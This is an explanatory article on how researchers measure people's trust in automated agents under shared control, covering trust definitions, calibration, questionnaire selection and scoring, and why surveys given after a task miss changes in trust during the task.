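# Measuring trust in an automated agent during real-time shared control

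## What is being measured when a person and an agent share control

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to measure trust in automation since at least the 1980s, because people sometimes don't step in when an automated system is failing, or refuse to use one that would have helped them. Under shared control, a person and a machine (the "agent") act on the same system during the same task, so researchers have to work out how much the person trusts the agent while the person is busy controlling the system.

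Lane-keeping assistance in cars is an everyday example of shared control. When the car drifts toward a lane marking on a motorway, a motor turns the wheel back and the driver feels the torque in her hands. She can let the wheel move or push against it. *A review of shared control in automated vehicles* describes a design in which pushing back gives her full control, for instance so that she can overtake. If she says afterwards that she trusts the system, she may mean that it is good at finding the lane, or that she feels safe leaving the lane to it. A passenger who watched her hands might also say that she trusts it, because she never fought the wheel, and an engineer who had only the car's position log might say so because the car stayed centred. These four things are usually true together, but any of them can be true without the others, and each requires a different instrument to measure.

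### Trust and its neighbours

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help her reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and has something to lose. This is the most widely used definition. Both uncertainty and risk matter in study design. When nothing is at stake, a person may give a high rating that has little to do with how much she would trust the agent while driving at 120 km/h.

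Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, within a sequence they borrow from social psychology. Beliefs about the agent shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the agent, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. The act is reliance, which here means letting the agent steer or leaving its steering uncorrected. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Scoring these operators by their behaviour would wrongly label them distrustful.

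Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, namely how well it deserves trust given what it can do in the current situation. The difference between trustworthiness and trust is most visible in accidents. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also rely on an agent less than its trustworthiness warrants. Lee and See also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

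Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Suppose the driver rates her trust at 6 out of 7 on a freshly painted motorway, and at 6 again in roadworks where old and new markings cross. In the roadworks her trust is poorly calibrated, and she is overtrusting the system, because it can no longer do what she expects of it. If she had rated it 2 on the good road, she would have been undertrusting it, which Lee and See call distrust. Reliance can be misplaced even when trust is well calibrated, for example if she correctly lowers her rating to 2 in the roadworks but still lets the system steer because she is busy reading diversion signs.

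A trust score alone therefore cannot show whether trust is calibrated. A researcher also needs to measure what the agent could do at that place and time, and needs some way of relating the two measurements, since 6 out of 7 on a rating scale and 94 percent of curves taken correctly are not in the same units. Lee and See add two finer properties that are important in real-time work. Resolution is how far trust moves when the agent's capability moves. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment, rather than only its long-run level. If a system works perfectly on half the road and fails on the other half, a driver with middling trust throughout is about right on average, but trusts the system too little where it works and too much where it fails.

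### From a judgement about the agent to an outcome

A second model shows which stage of the trust process each instrument measures. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about colleagues and managers, but automation researchers later adopted its model. The model begins with perceived trustworthiness, which among people consists of ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See's counterparts for a machine are how well it performs, how it works and what its designers built it for. These perceptions, together with the person's general readiness to trust, produce trust. Trust may then lead the person to take a risk on the other party, and the outcome changes how trustworthy that party looks next time.

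Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sorted thirty existing measures by the part of this chain each captures. Their scheme applies to the lane-keeping car roughly as follows.

| Link in the chain | What it is for the driver | What researchers record |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | Her judgement of how well the system finds the lane | Questionnaire answers about the system |
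| Trust | Her expectation that it will keep her safe | Questionnaire answers about her own trust |
| Risk-taking | Letting the wheel turn under her hands | Overrides, and the time she steers herself |
| Outcome | The car stays in its lane or crosses the line | Task performance |

The first two rows are hard to separate in practice. Seven of the sixteen kinds of self-report that Kohn and colleagues list measure both perceived trustworthiness and trust, so a total score from one of these combines a person's opinion of the machine with their attitude toward depending on it.

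Perceived risk comes between the second row and the third. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person acts on her trust only if it exceeds the risk she perceives. A driver who lets the system steer on a wide dry road but takes the wheel on a narrow bridge may therefore trust it equally in both places. Mayer and colleagues also describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done. His cooperation looks like trust to an onlooker, but it comes from the absence of risk. Shared control also limits risk. Because the driver's hands are on the wheel, she risks only what can go wrong before she notices and corrects it, and a person with quite modest trust might accept that much.

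Outcomes are an even less direct measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues accept the joint performance of person and machine as a proxy only under strict control, with an agent that is always right, so that any error must come from the person's failure to go along with it. Outside those conditions, joint performance can be good without trust, as when a skilled driver keeps a car in its lane while constantly resisting a bad assistant.

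### Two ways of sharing control

In blended control a computer mixes the two inputs continuously. If u is the command that the machine finally carries out, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the agent's share, then

u = (1 − a) × human input + a × agent input.

For example, a person might use a joystick to command a robot arm to move left at 4 cm per second while the agent, heading for a different cup, commands 6 cm per second to the right. If the agent's mixing weight a is 0.5, the arm moves right at 1 cm per second, and she would have to command 6 cm per second to the left to hold it still. If a is 0.25, her original command moves the arm left at 1.5 cm per second. How hard a person pushes therefore depends on the mixing weight as well as on her opinion of the agent, and a raw record of joystick force reflects both.

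Designers can vary the weight according to the agent's confidence about what the person wants, or safety quantities such as the distance to an obstacle. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes both approaches and warns that a system that often overrides its user without clear justification can erode the user's trust. The way control is shared can therefore change the trust being measured.

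The other form is takeover at will. The person steers alone while she is touching the controls, and the agent steers alone the rest of the time, so a in the formula jumps between 1 and 0. In *SAPS*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried both forms on a robot driven by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They used three versions, all of which gave the robot full control when the person did nothing. When she was active, the first version gave each side half the command, the second gave her all of it, and the third set the agent's share by how well the two directions agreed. That share was about 0.998 when person and robot pushed the same way, 0.5 at right angles and 0.002 when they were directly opposed.

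Fourteen people used each version in simulation. On average they steered 46.5 percent of the time under equal blending and 32.2 percent under takeover, with large differences between individuals. The robot's policy and the tasks were the same in both versions, and only the mixing rule differed. One of the tasks required the person to keep pushing against the robot's direction, which is where a fixed half share of control works worst for that person. Zhou and colleagues were studying workload and collected no trust ratings, but their results show that it is risky to read control time as trust. Control times from a blended system and a takeover system are not directly comparable.

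*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses a distinction from 1978: control is shared when human and computer work on the same task at the same time, and traded when they work on it at different times. By that definition, takeover is traded control. For measuring trust, this distinction matters less than what the two forms have in common, which is that the person can act at any instant, so her doing nothing is also data. Another distinction in the paper, between physically linked controls and inputs blended in software, does affect measurement. In a car, the driver and the motor act on the same steering wheel, so she feels every disagreement. When software blends her joystick input with the agent's to move a robot arm, she has to see the disagreement in the arm's motion, and she may not know which part of that motion was hers.

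*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that guessed which object the person wanted and took more control as its confidence in the guess rose. The 25 participants used the arm with and without a display or spoken message naming its current guess, while the guessing and blending software stayed the same. People made fewer corrections when they knew the guess. Showing them the robot's confidence in every candidate object did not consistently raise trust more than naming the guess alone. The drop in corrections may well reflect better information about the robot's goal, but a researcher who had only the joystick log could easily have reported it as a rise in trust.

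### How this differs from accepting or rejecting advice

Much trust research has used a simpler arrangement, in which the machine gives a recommendation, the person accepts or rejects it, and the next case comes up. Baggage screening with an automatic detector is a typical example. De Winter and colleagues exclude such warnings and decision aids from shared control, because the person alone makes and carries out the decision.

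Agreement is easy to calculate in an advice task. If a screener follows 80 of 100 recommendations, her agreement rate is 80 percent. A steering task has no comparable count of decisions. The simulated trials that Zhou and colleagues ran lasted up to 30 seconds with 20 control updates per second, and it would be absurd to treat the resulting 600 updates as separate decisions to trust the robot. Aaperson steering also doesn't have to respond to the agent as a screener must respond to a recommendation, yet her lack of input is still counted as a response. She may agree with the agent, may not have noticed what it is doing, or may be about to act.

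For *Human-Agent Collaborations*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2019) built a video game to study shared control. An agent helps the player aim at incoming missiles, the player can correct the aim at any time, and the software logs each correction. They object that the usual questionnaires, given before or after a session, each capture trust at one point in time, while control shifts between the player and the agent throughout. Whether the log of corrections measures trust better is an empirical question that takes a little statistics to answer.

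### Latent variables, correlation and variance explained

Trust is a latent variable, which means researchers cannot observe it directly and instead infer it from proxies such as ratings, overrides and scores. No instrument measures trust accurately enough to serve as a reference, so researchers mostly check these proxies against each other.

The usual measure of how two scores are related is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. To compute it, one expresses each person's two scores as distances from the group averages, in units of the standard deviation (the typical spread). r is the product of the two distances, averaged over people. A value of +1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means a falling line, and 0 means no straight-line relation. Suppose five drivers rate their trust at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and override the system 8, 9, 4, 6 and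 3 times. Then r is −0.81, which means that the more trusting drivers generally overrode the system less.

Squaring r gives the share of variance explained, here 0.65. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the best straight line through the five points is used to predict each driver's overrides from her rating, the squared errors add up to 35 percent of the total from guessing the average for every driver. An r of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variance, and an r of 0.3 explains 9 percent, leaving 91 percent to skill, workload, road conditions, measurement noise and other differences between people.

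*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) concludes that trust and reliance generally correlate positively but imperfectly, and that the strength of the link between what people report and what they do varies widely. A correlation across people also doesn't show whether one person's reliance changes with her trust. The five drivers above differ from each other in the expected direction, but any one of them may not override the agent more in the minute when her own trust drops. Testing this requires repeated measurements of the same driver.

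### What the measurement is for

How often and how quickly trust must be measured depends on what the measurement is for. Belsare and colleagues wanted to compare interfaces, so a questionnaire after each condition was frequent enough. *The more you know* (Kraus and colleagues, 2019) proposes calibrated trust as a benchmark for designing driving automation. This also involves comparing designs, but it requires a measure of the automation's capability alongside the trust ratings. Random errors in individual scores do limited harm in such comparisons because they partly cancel when researchers average over participants.

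An investigator who wants to know when a person lost trust in an agent needs timestamped measurements. Suppose a lane-keeping system pulls the car toward an exit in the fourth minute of a twenty-minute drive. A single trust rating at the end cannot distinguish a sharp fall and recovery from mild unease throughout, but sampling trust every few seconds might. The samples must be collected during the drive but can be analyzed later.

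Using trust to change the agent's behaviour is much more demanding. Daronnat and colleagues hope for agents that can give the person the right amount of control as trust shifts. Such an agent has to estimate trust before each adjustment, using only past data. *A review of shared control in automated vehicles* covers 20 driver experiments, in which the most common basis for adjusting the system's authority was the driver's state, including distraction, drowsiness and grip strength. A car's controller could use an estimate of trust in the same way, but the estimate would have to be right for one driver on one bend, because there would be no other participants to average over.

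## Choosing and scoring a trust questionnaire

A researcher who wants drivers to report their own trust can use a published questionnaire or write new questions. Custom scales were the most common trust measure of any kind in the literature that Kohn and colleagues reviewed, and most consisted of a single question about how much the person trusted the system. Such a question may work well, but usually nobody has checked, and its scores are hard to compare with those from other studies.

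The most widely used published questionnaire is the checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury built in 2000 from words people associated with trust. One of its several names, "Trust in Automation Scale", is almost identical to the name of a different questionnaire by Körber, so a methods section should always give the authors' surnames.

### What the main questionnaires contain

| Questionnaire | Items | What the person rates | What the score captures |
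|---|---|---|---|
| Jian checklist | 12 | Statements about deceit, harm, reliability, integrity and trust, from 1 to 7 | Perceived trustworthiness and trust |
| Körber's Trust in Automation | 19 | Statements about competence, understanding, familiarity, the developers and trust | Perceived trustworthiness and trust |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) | 16 | A robot's performance and moral qualities | Perceived trustworthiness and trust |
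| Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI | 40, or 14 in the short form | The percentage of the time that a robot meets each criterion | Perceived trustworthiness and trust |
| Trust in Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | 9 | Her understanding of the system, and its performance | Perceived trustworthiness |
| Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD) | 6 | Statements about automated driving in one situation, from 1 to 7 | Trust in that situation |
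| Single item | 1 | "I can trust the agent" | Trust |

The last column follows Kohn and colleagues, except for the STS-AD, which they don't cover. TOAST is the easiest to misread because its nine items cover how well the person understands the system and how well the system performs, which are reasons for trusting it rather than trust itself.

The total score on Körber's questionnaire is also hard to interpret. The *Trust in Automation (TiA)* entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, lists all 19 items. Only two of them, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", are directly about trust. Two others are about experience with similar systems, and three are about automated systems in general. A driver who has owned a car with lane-keeping would therefore get a higher total than a novice who thinks equally well of the system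 being tested. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the parts separately. The database's reviewers scored the questionnaire's development at 62 percent on a checklist of good practice. Körber reported tests of reliability and validity, but had fewer than ten participants per initial item and added two items after the analysis.

Ullman and Malle designed the MDMT for robots, so some of the moral qualities it covers may make no sense for a motor on a steering column. Participants can decline any question that doesn't apply, but two drivers' average scores may then be based on different questions. In a lane-keeping study, it would be safer to use only the performance items, which Ullman and Malle regard as central to trust in automation.

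Schaefer's percentages have an advantage for studying calibration because they are in the same units as a success rate. If a person estimates that a robot arm succeeds 70 percent of the time and the log shows 94 percent, a researcher can compare the two numbers. This only works for criteria that the researcher can check in the log. The estimate is also a belief about the robot, so it measures calibration of perceived trustworthiness more than calibration of trust.

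Of these questionnaires, the STS-AD is the closest to shared control. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* reports a driving simulator test in which people drove one route with automated lane keeping alone and another with adaptive cruise control added. The results supported treating trust in a particular situation as separate from general trust in automation. A researcher who expects trust to differ between a motorway and roadworks may well prefer the STS-AD to the longer scales.

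### Scoring one Jian answer sheet

On the Jian checklist, a high rating means distrust on items 1 to 5 and trust on items 6 to 12. To compute one total, a researcher first reverses the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, so 1 becomes 7 and 4 stays at 4. The answers below come from an invented driver who has just driven for twenty minutes with a lane-keeping system.

| Item, shortened | Answer | Scored value |
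|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| 2. Underhanded | 1 | 7 |
| 3. I am suspicious of it | 3 | 5 |
| 4. I am wary of it | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Harmful outcome | 2 | 6 |
| 6. I am confident in it | 5 | 5 |
| 7. Provides security | 4 | 4 |
| 8. Has integrity | 4 | 4 |
| 9. Dependable | 5 | 5 |
| 10. Reliable | 5 | 5 |
| 11. I can trust it | 5 | 5 |
| 12. I am familiar with it | 6 | 6 |

The 12 scored values add up to 61, so their mean is 5.08. If the researcher forgets the reversal, the sum is 47 and the mean is 3.92. A driver on the trusting side of the scale then appears just below its midpoint of 4.

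Failing to reverse the distrust items does more damage when the researcher compares people. Suppose another driver dislikes the system and answers 6, 5, 6, 7 and 5 on the distrust items and 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 4 on the rest. Her correct mean is 28 / 12 = 2.33, well below the first driver's 5.08. Without reversal it is 46 / 12 = 3.83, and the two drivers look the same. Because trust and distrust answers cancel out, a study could also miss a real difference between two agents.

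A reverse-scoring mistake is easy to find by correlating each scored item with the sum of the other eleven. If items 1 to 5 all have negative correlations, the researcher probably forgot to reverse them, or reversed answers that the survey software had already reversed.

### One total or two scores

Researchers who use the Jian checklist disagree about whether to compute a total score. Jian and colleagues thought of trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. On that view, it makes sense to reverse the distrust scores before adding them to the trust scores. But if trust and distrust are separate attitudes, a person can have a lot of both. Our driver might trust the system on a clear motorway and distrust it in roadworks, and the total would then indicate moderate trust.

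The usual way to examine this is factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying dimensions that can reproduce the correlations between items. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people each watch two videos, one of an automated car and one of a chatbot. One system performed well and the other badly. Participants filled in the checklist after each video. A single dimension fitted their answers poorly, with an RMSEA (a standard index of misfit) of 0.157, compared with the study's target of less than 0.06. Two dimensions fitted better, with the distrust items on one and the trust items on the other.

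The item "wary" belonged about equally to both dimensions, and "familiar" had little in common with the other items. Neither result is surprising for a shared-control system. A driver told to keep her hands on the wheel has reason to be wary even of a system she trusts, and she may be familiar with a system because it has often failed. Scharowski and colleagues advise dropping both items, leaving the others unreversed and reporting separate averages for distrust and trust. The invented driver scores 8 / 4 = 2.0 for distrust and 28 / 6 = 4.67 for trust. Even this version fitted imperfectly, with an RMSEA of 0.110. The paper's 2025 revision, *To Trust or Distrust AI*, keeps the conclusion that the checklist has two dimensions.

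*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence (2025)* also found two dimensions but still supports using a total score. Its participants read short descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly, or that treated users fairly or unfairly, and the total score distinguished the good systems from the bad in every case. The paper notes that the two dimensions could result from wording, since all the trust items are positive statements and all the distrust items are negative. People who tend to agree with any statement would make the items split into two groups even if trust and distrust were a single attitude.

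Scharowski and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. Distrust correlated at 0.46 with negative emotions such as fear, but only at −0.14 with positive emotions, while trust correlated more strongly with positive emotions than with negative ones. This pattern would be expected if trust and distrust were different attitudes. But a habit of agreeing could also produce part of it, because the emotion questionnaire also consists of positive and negative items. Resolving this would require statements that express the same content in both positive and negative wording.

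Two scores are still the better choice, because anyone can compute the total from them later. They can also reveal careless answering. A participant who answers 6 on every item gets a plausible total of 4.33, but separate scores of 6 for trust and 6 for distrust. She may hold both attitudes, or she may not have been reading. Scharowski and colleagues included two items that told participants which answer to give, to catch those who weren't reading.

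### What a reliability coefficient can and cannot tell

The defence of the total in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* rests partly on its high internal consistency, meaning that people answer the items in similar ways. Researchers usually report this as Cronbach's alpha. When all items have the same variance, it depends on only two things, the number of items k and their average correlation r:

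alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, used such coefficients in a meta-analysis to identify the best-validated trust questionnaires and the factors they share. They ask for an alpha above 0.7 from an experimental scale and above 0.8 from an established one, but no higher than 0.95, or even 0.9, since a higher value suggests that the items repeat each other. They also warn that alpha assumes a single dimension and rises as a scale gets longer.

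The warning applies to the Jian checklist. Its seven trust items could correlate with each other at 0.7, and its five distrust items could do the same, with no correlation between the two groups. Then 31 of the 66 pairs of items would have a correlation of 0.7 and the other 35 would have a correlation of zero, giving an average correlation r of 0.33 and an alpha of 0.85. A checklist that measured two unrelated attitudes would thus pass the test for an established scale, so the alpha of 0.94 in the vignette studies is weak evidence that the checklist measures one thing.

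Razin and Feigh recommend another coefficient, McDonald's omega, which makes fewer assumptions and can show how much of the variance comes from a general factor shared by all the items. A researcher with too few participants for a factor analysis can at least report reliability separately for trust and distrust.

### When two questionnaires disagree

Two trust questionnaires can each be highly reliable and still disagree. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the Jian checklist with a scale by Chancey and colleagues (2017), which has separate parts for the automation's performance, process and purpose. They reanalysed answers from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments, who tracked a target with a joystick while an imperfect alarm system monitored the engine gauges. Their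 multilevel analysis separated differences between people from changes in each person's scores across trials.

The two scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust items predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale to a small or medium degree, but the distrust items predicted none of them. In one of the original experiments, whether there was an effect on trust depended on the questionnaire. Students doing three tasks at once gave higher ratings on the Jian checklist than students doing two, but the two groups' ratings on the Chancey scale did not differ.

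Scharowski and colleagues found much closer agreement between Jian's trust items and the eight-item Trust Scale for the AI Context, with a correlation of 0.93. One reason is that Hoffman and colleagues based that scale partly on Jian's items. Another is that Scharowski's participants had watched either a flawless system or one that nearly hit a pedestrian or got basic facts wrong, and almost any sensible questionnaire will detect a difference that large. In the flight simulator, all the students used the same alarm system, so there was much less difference for the scales to detect. Most shared-control studies are closer to the flight simulator study, since they compare versions of an agent that all work reasonably well.

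The Jian checklist has other known weaknesses. Kohn and colleagues cite Schaefer's finding that it is less sensitive than other measures, and a finding by Gutzwiller and colleagues (2019) that its scores are positively biased. A bias that raises every score equally doesn't affect a comparison between two agents, but it matters when a researcher treats a mean above 4 as proof that people trust an agent, or uses the score to judge calibration.

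### Are the steps on a rating scale equal?

A scale is ordinal if only the order of its answers is certain, and interval if equal steps also stand for equal amounts of what it measures. Suppose two drivers rate their trust in an agent from 1 to 10. After an improvement to the agent, one driver's rating rises from 2 to 4 and the other's from 8 to 10. Both ratings rose by two points, but the drivers' trust may not have grown equally. The first driver may have gone from refusing to use the system to trying it, and the second from very satisfied to slightly more satisfied.

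Averaging ratings assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose three drivers rate agent A at 5, 5 and 5, and agent B at 2, 5 and 9. The means are 5 for A and 5.33 for B, so B seems to be slightly ahead. But if steps at the low end of the scale represent larger differences in trust than steps at the high end, answers of 2, 5 and 9 might correspond to true trust levels of 1, 6 and 9. The means would then be 6 for A and 5.33 for B, putting A ahead. The median, or middle answer, is the same for both agents however the steps are spaced.

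Most researchers average the ratings anyway, and adding up many items makes the scores finer without making the steps equal. A sensible precaution, especially when the difference in average trust is small, is to repeat the comparison with a test that uses only the order of the scores. Scharowski and colleagues did this because their data broke the assumptions of the usual test on means. The large difference in trust between good and bad systems appeared in both tests. The difference between the car and the chatbot explained less than 1 percent of the variance in trust scores, and it was significant in the test on means but not in the test on ranks.

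Percentage changes in trust scores are harder to defend because the scale has no true zero. A fall from 5 to 4 on a scale numbered 1 to 7 is therefore not a 20 percent loss of trust. If the same seven answers were numbered 0 to 6, the same fall would be 25 percent.

### One item against many

A single item is faster to answer. In an experiment with ten runs, each participant would give 120 answers if they completed the Jian checklist after every run, but only ten with the single item. The single item is also the only questionnaire here that someone could plausibly answer while steering. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a road study that shows the longer form is workable when sessions are spread out. Fifteen drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Their scores on the Jian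 checklist rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth.

With a single item, the researcher can't average out a slip or a misreading, or compute internal consistency. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* provides some indirect evidence of how much reliability is lost. It develops a three-item version of the Jian checklist from items 6, 10 and 11 ("confident", "reliable" and "can trust"), which had an alpha of 0.97. Solving the alpha formula with k = 3 gives an average correlation between items of about 0.92, which is also a rough estimate of the reliability of one item alone.

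That estimate is probably too optimistic for shared control. Half of the participants had read about an untrustworthy assistant, which widened the spread of opinions and so raised every correlation. But 0.97 is above Razin and Feigh's ceiling, which suggests the three items are close to being the same question, so asking all three mostly protects against accidental wrong answers.

Item 11, "I can trust the agent", is the best candidate for a single-item measure. It was among the strongest items in the vignette studies, and in the data of Scharowski and colleagues the two dimensions together accounted for 90 percent of its variance. In a teleoperation experiment described in a later section, a single item and a long scale correlated at 0.873, so they shared about 76 percent of their variance. When a study needs a quick measure, Kohn and colleagues recommend taking an item from a longer published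 scale and citing the scale. Scharowski and colleagues advise against single items for complex attitudes, though they used one to check how risky their videos seemed.

The three-item version has no items about integrity, but its scores still fell when the assistant treated users unfairly. People seem to draw on whatever they know about a system when they answer a general question about trust, so missing items matter less than one might expect. But after a drop from 6 to 3, the researcher can't tell whether the person now thinks the agent is incompetent, unpredictable or ill-intentioned.

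### A rule for shared-control studies

For most studies of shared control, the best choice is to give the Jian checklist after each condition, score trust and distrust separately, and use item 11 alone when participants have no time for more. If there are too many conditions for twelve items, the three-item version can replace the checklist. Because item 11 is also in the checklist, the researcher can check how well it correlates with items 6 to 10 for her own participants. If the correlation is low, she shouldn't treat ratings from item 11 alone as a substitute for the full scale.

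Other questionnaires suit narrower questions. TOAST is better for studying whether people understand the agent, Schaefer's 14 items for comparing people's beliefs with the agent's actual success rate, and the STS-AD for comparing traffic situations. If people's prior attitudes might explain the results, researchers should give them a scale of general readiness to trust machines before the first run. A scale of readiness to trust other people is a poor substitute, since in the vignette studies it was mostly unrelated to trust in AI.

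The validation evidence comes mainly from people who watched videos, read descriptions or responded to alarms, so a pilot with the actual controls is worthwhile. It should include a question about what participants took "the agent" to mean. When software blends two joystick commands, a person who rates "the system" as unreliable may be rating the arm's overall movement, which depends partly on her own commands.

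## What a survey after the task cannot show

Researchers usually give a trust questionnaire once, after the run. Even if they choose and score it well, they get one number for the whole run, during which the person's trust may have fallen and recovered more than once.

### Two drives with the same average

Suppose Ana and Bea each drive for twenty minutes with a lane-keeping system, and a researcher knows each driver's true trust in the system, on a scale from 1 to 7, at every two-minute mark.

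| Minute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Bea | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Ana's system pulled the car toward an exit in the fourth minute and then worked perfectly. Bea's worked perfectly for eight minutes and then slowly got worse. The two rows contain the same ten trust values in a different order, so the average (5.5), median, lowest value and spread are identical. But Ana finished the drive at 7 and Bea at 3, and Bea is probably more likely to switch the system off on the way home.

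If the researcher asks a single trust question at the end, the answers depend on how each driver condenses twenty minutes into one number. These are some simple rules she might follow:

| What the driver reports | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the whole drive | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Half the average plus half the final value | 6.25 | 4.25 |
| Half the average plus half the first value | 6.25 | 6.25 |
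| Midway between her lowest and final values | 5 | 3 |
| Only how she feels now | 7 | 3 |

Under the second rule, which gives the end extra weight, Ana would probably circle 6 and Bea 4. A researcher who read these answers as averages would wrongly conclude that Ana had trusted her system more over the whole drive. A driver whose trust stayed at 6 throughout would also circle 6, so no scoring method can show from Ana's answer when her trust fell, how far it fell or how long it stayed down. A longer questionnaire doesn't help, because the driver answers all its items at the same moment.

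Whether this arithmetic matters in practice depends on how much trust changes during a real run and how people arrive at their survey answers.

### The robot experiments of Desai, Steinfeld and Yanco

The classic test comes from Munjal Desai and Holly Yanco at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Aaron Steinfeld at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people took a real robot through a slalom course. They could switch between letting the robot steer itself and sharing the steering with it. They had enough to do that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time and keep up with a secondary task.

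In three of the conditions, the robot's reliability dropped at preset places early, midway or late in the run. After each wrong turn, a recorded voice announced the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty for them. Participants filled in the Jian checklist at the end of each run. The drops affected their trust, their switching between modes and their opinion of their own performance.

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, searched the same data for signs of lost trust during the run. They counted 125 mode switches in the early-drop condition, 181 in the middle-drop and 94 in the late-drop. Among switches that followed a warning, people ignored more warnings before switching when the drop came early, perhaps because they did not yet know the robot well enough to recognise a fault. The number of ignored warnings correlated at −0.40 with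 trust on the survey after the run. The survey therefore picked up some of what had gone wrong, but the two measures shared only 16 percent of their variance.

The second experiment, described in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), added trust ratings at regular intervals during the run. Operators also answered a conventional questionnaire afterwards. Yanco's lecture in *Designing Robots for Humans* describes the setup. Operators had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting objects and finish quickly, and their pay depended on their time, collisions, wrong turns and secondary tasks. Twelve people used the robot without a display of its confidence, and sixteen used it with one.

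Yanco compared conditions by the area under each person's trust curve during the run, a measure the next section explains. Early drops in reliability affected this measure differently from middle or late drops. The questionnaire after the run did not show the trust that people had lost early on.

Ana's drive suggests how this can happen. Her trust falls in the fourth minute and takes until the sixteenth to recover, so she spends more than half of the drive below her starting level. By the time she sees the questionnaire, her trust is back at 7.

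The samples were small, however, so the experiment could have detected only a fairly large difference in questionnaire scores. Some of the masking may therefore be due to low statistical power. The questionnaire also differed from the repeated question in both content and timing. The experiment is good evidence that an early loss of trust can disappear from a post-task survey, but it doesn't show how much of the loss will usually disappear.

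The confidence display produced another result that a questionnaire alone would not have shown. The display did not change trust, but operators who had it switched modes more often, chose between the modes better and had a higher workload. This comparison is less reliable because the operators with the display were 22 years old on average, while those without it were 37.

### Trust inertia

Desai and colleagues also found in 2013 that trust has inertia, meaning it lags behind changes in what the agent can do. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review by Lewis, Sycara and Walker of trust in automation and robots, describes an older example. When John Lee and Neville Moray exposed operators to a continual fault, trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then gradually recovered even though the fault remained.

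Trust in the slalom robot seems to have fallen faster than it rose. In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues summarise the 2013 results by saying that trust fell steeply after each drop in reliability and climbed slowly while the robot performed well. The project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, also describes the effect of failures on trust as immediate. This is compatible with Lee and Moray's result, since trust can start to fall at once and keep falling while a fault continues.

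A survey after the task can miss an early failure because trust has already recovered, and inertia means it can also miss a late one because trust is still falling. Suppose that every two minutes, a driver's trust moves a quarter of the way from its current level to the level the system deserves. Her trust is at 7, which the system deserves, until a fault two minutes before the end of the drive lowers the deserved level to 3. At the end her trust is still 6, and the researcher may conclude that the fault hardly mattered. If the drive had continued for another eight minutes, her trust would have fallen to just below 4.

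### Which part of the run people remember

When people look back, they usually give recent events extra weight, which works against this second effect. Psychologists call this recency, and they call extra weight on early events primacy. Luebbers and colleagues tested for both by showing 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. The arm succeeded in two videos, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. Each person saw the videos in one of three orders and rated the robot's competence after each one, on a scale from 1 to 7. After the last video, they played a short memory game and then answered a final survey about the robot.

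| When the failures came | Competence, average of the six ratings | Competence, recalled at the end | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| In the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 3.65 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.59 |

People who saw the failures last remembered the robot as much less competent than they had rated it video by video. They also trusted it about one point less than the other two groups did. Failures at the start had no more effect than failures in the middle, so the experiment did not support a primacy effect.

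The result for competence is the stronger evidence of a memory bias, because both questions were about what the robot had done. Nobody rated trust between the videos, so the experiment can't show that trust ratings during a task would have escaped the bias. One trust item was about whether the robot *will* perform its tasks successfully. Someone who has watched a robot get steadily worse has good reason to expect more failures, so a low rating isn't necessarily a mistake.

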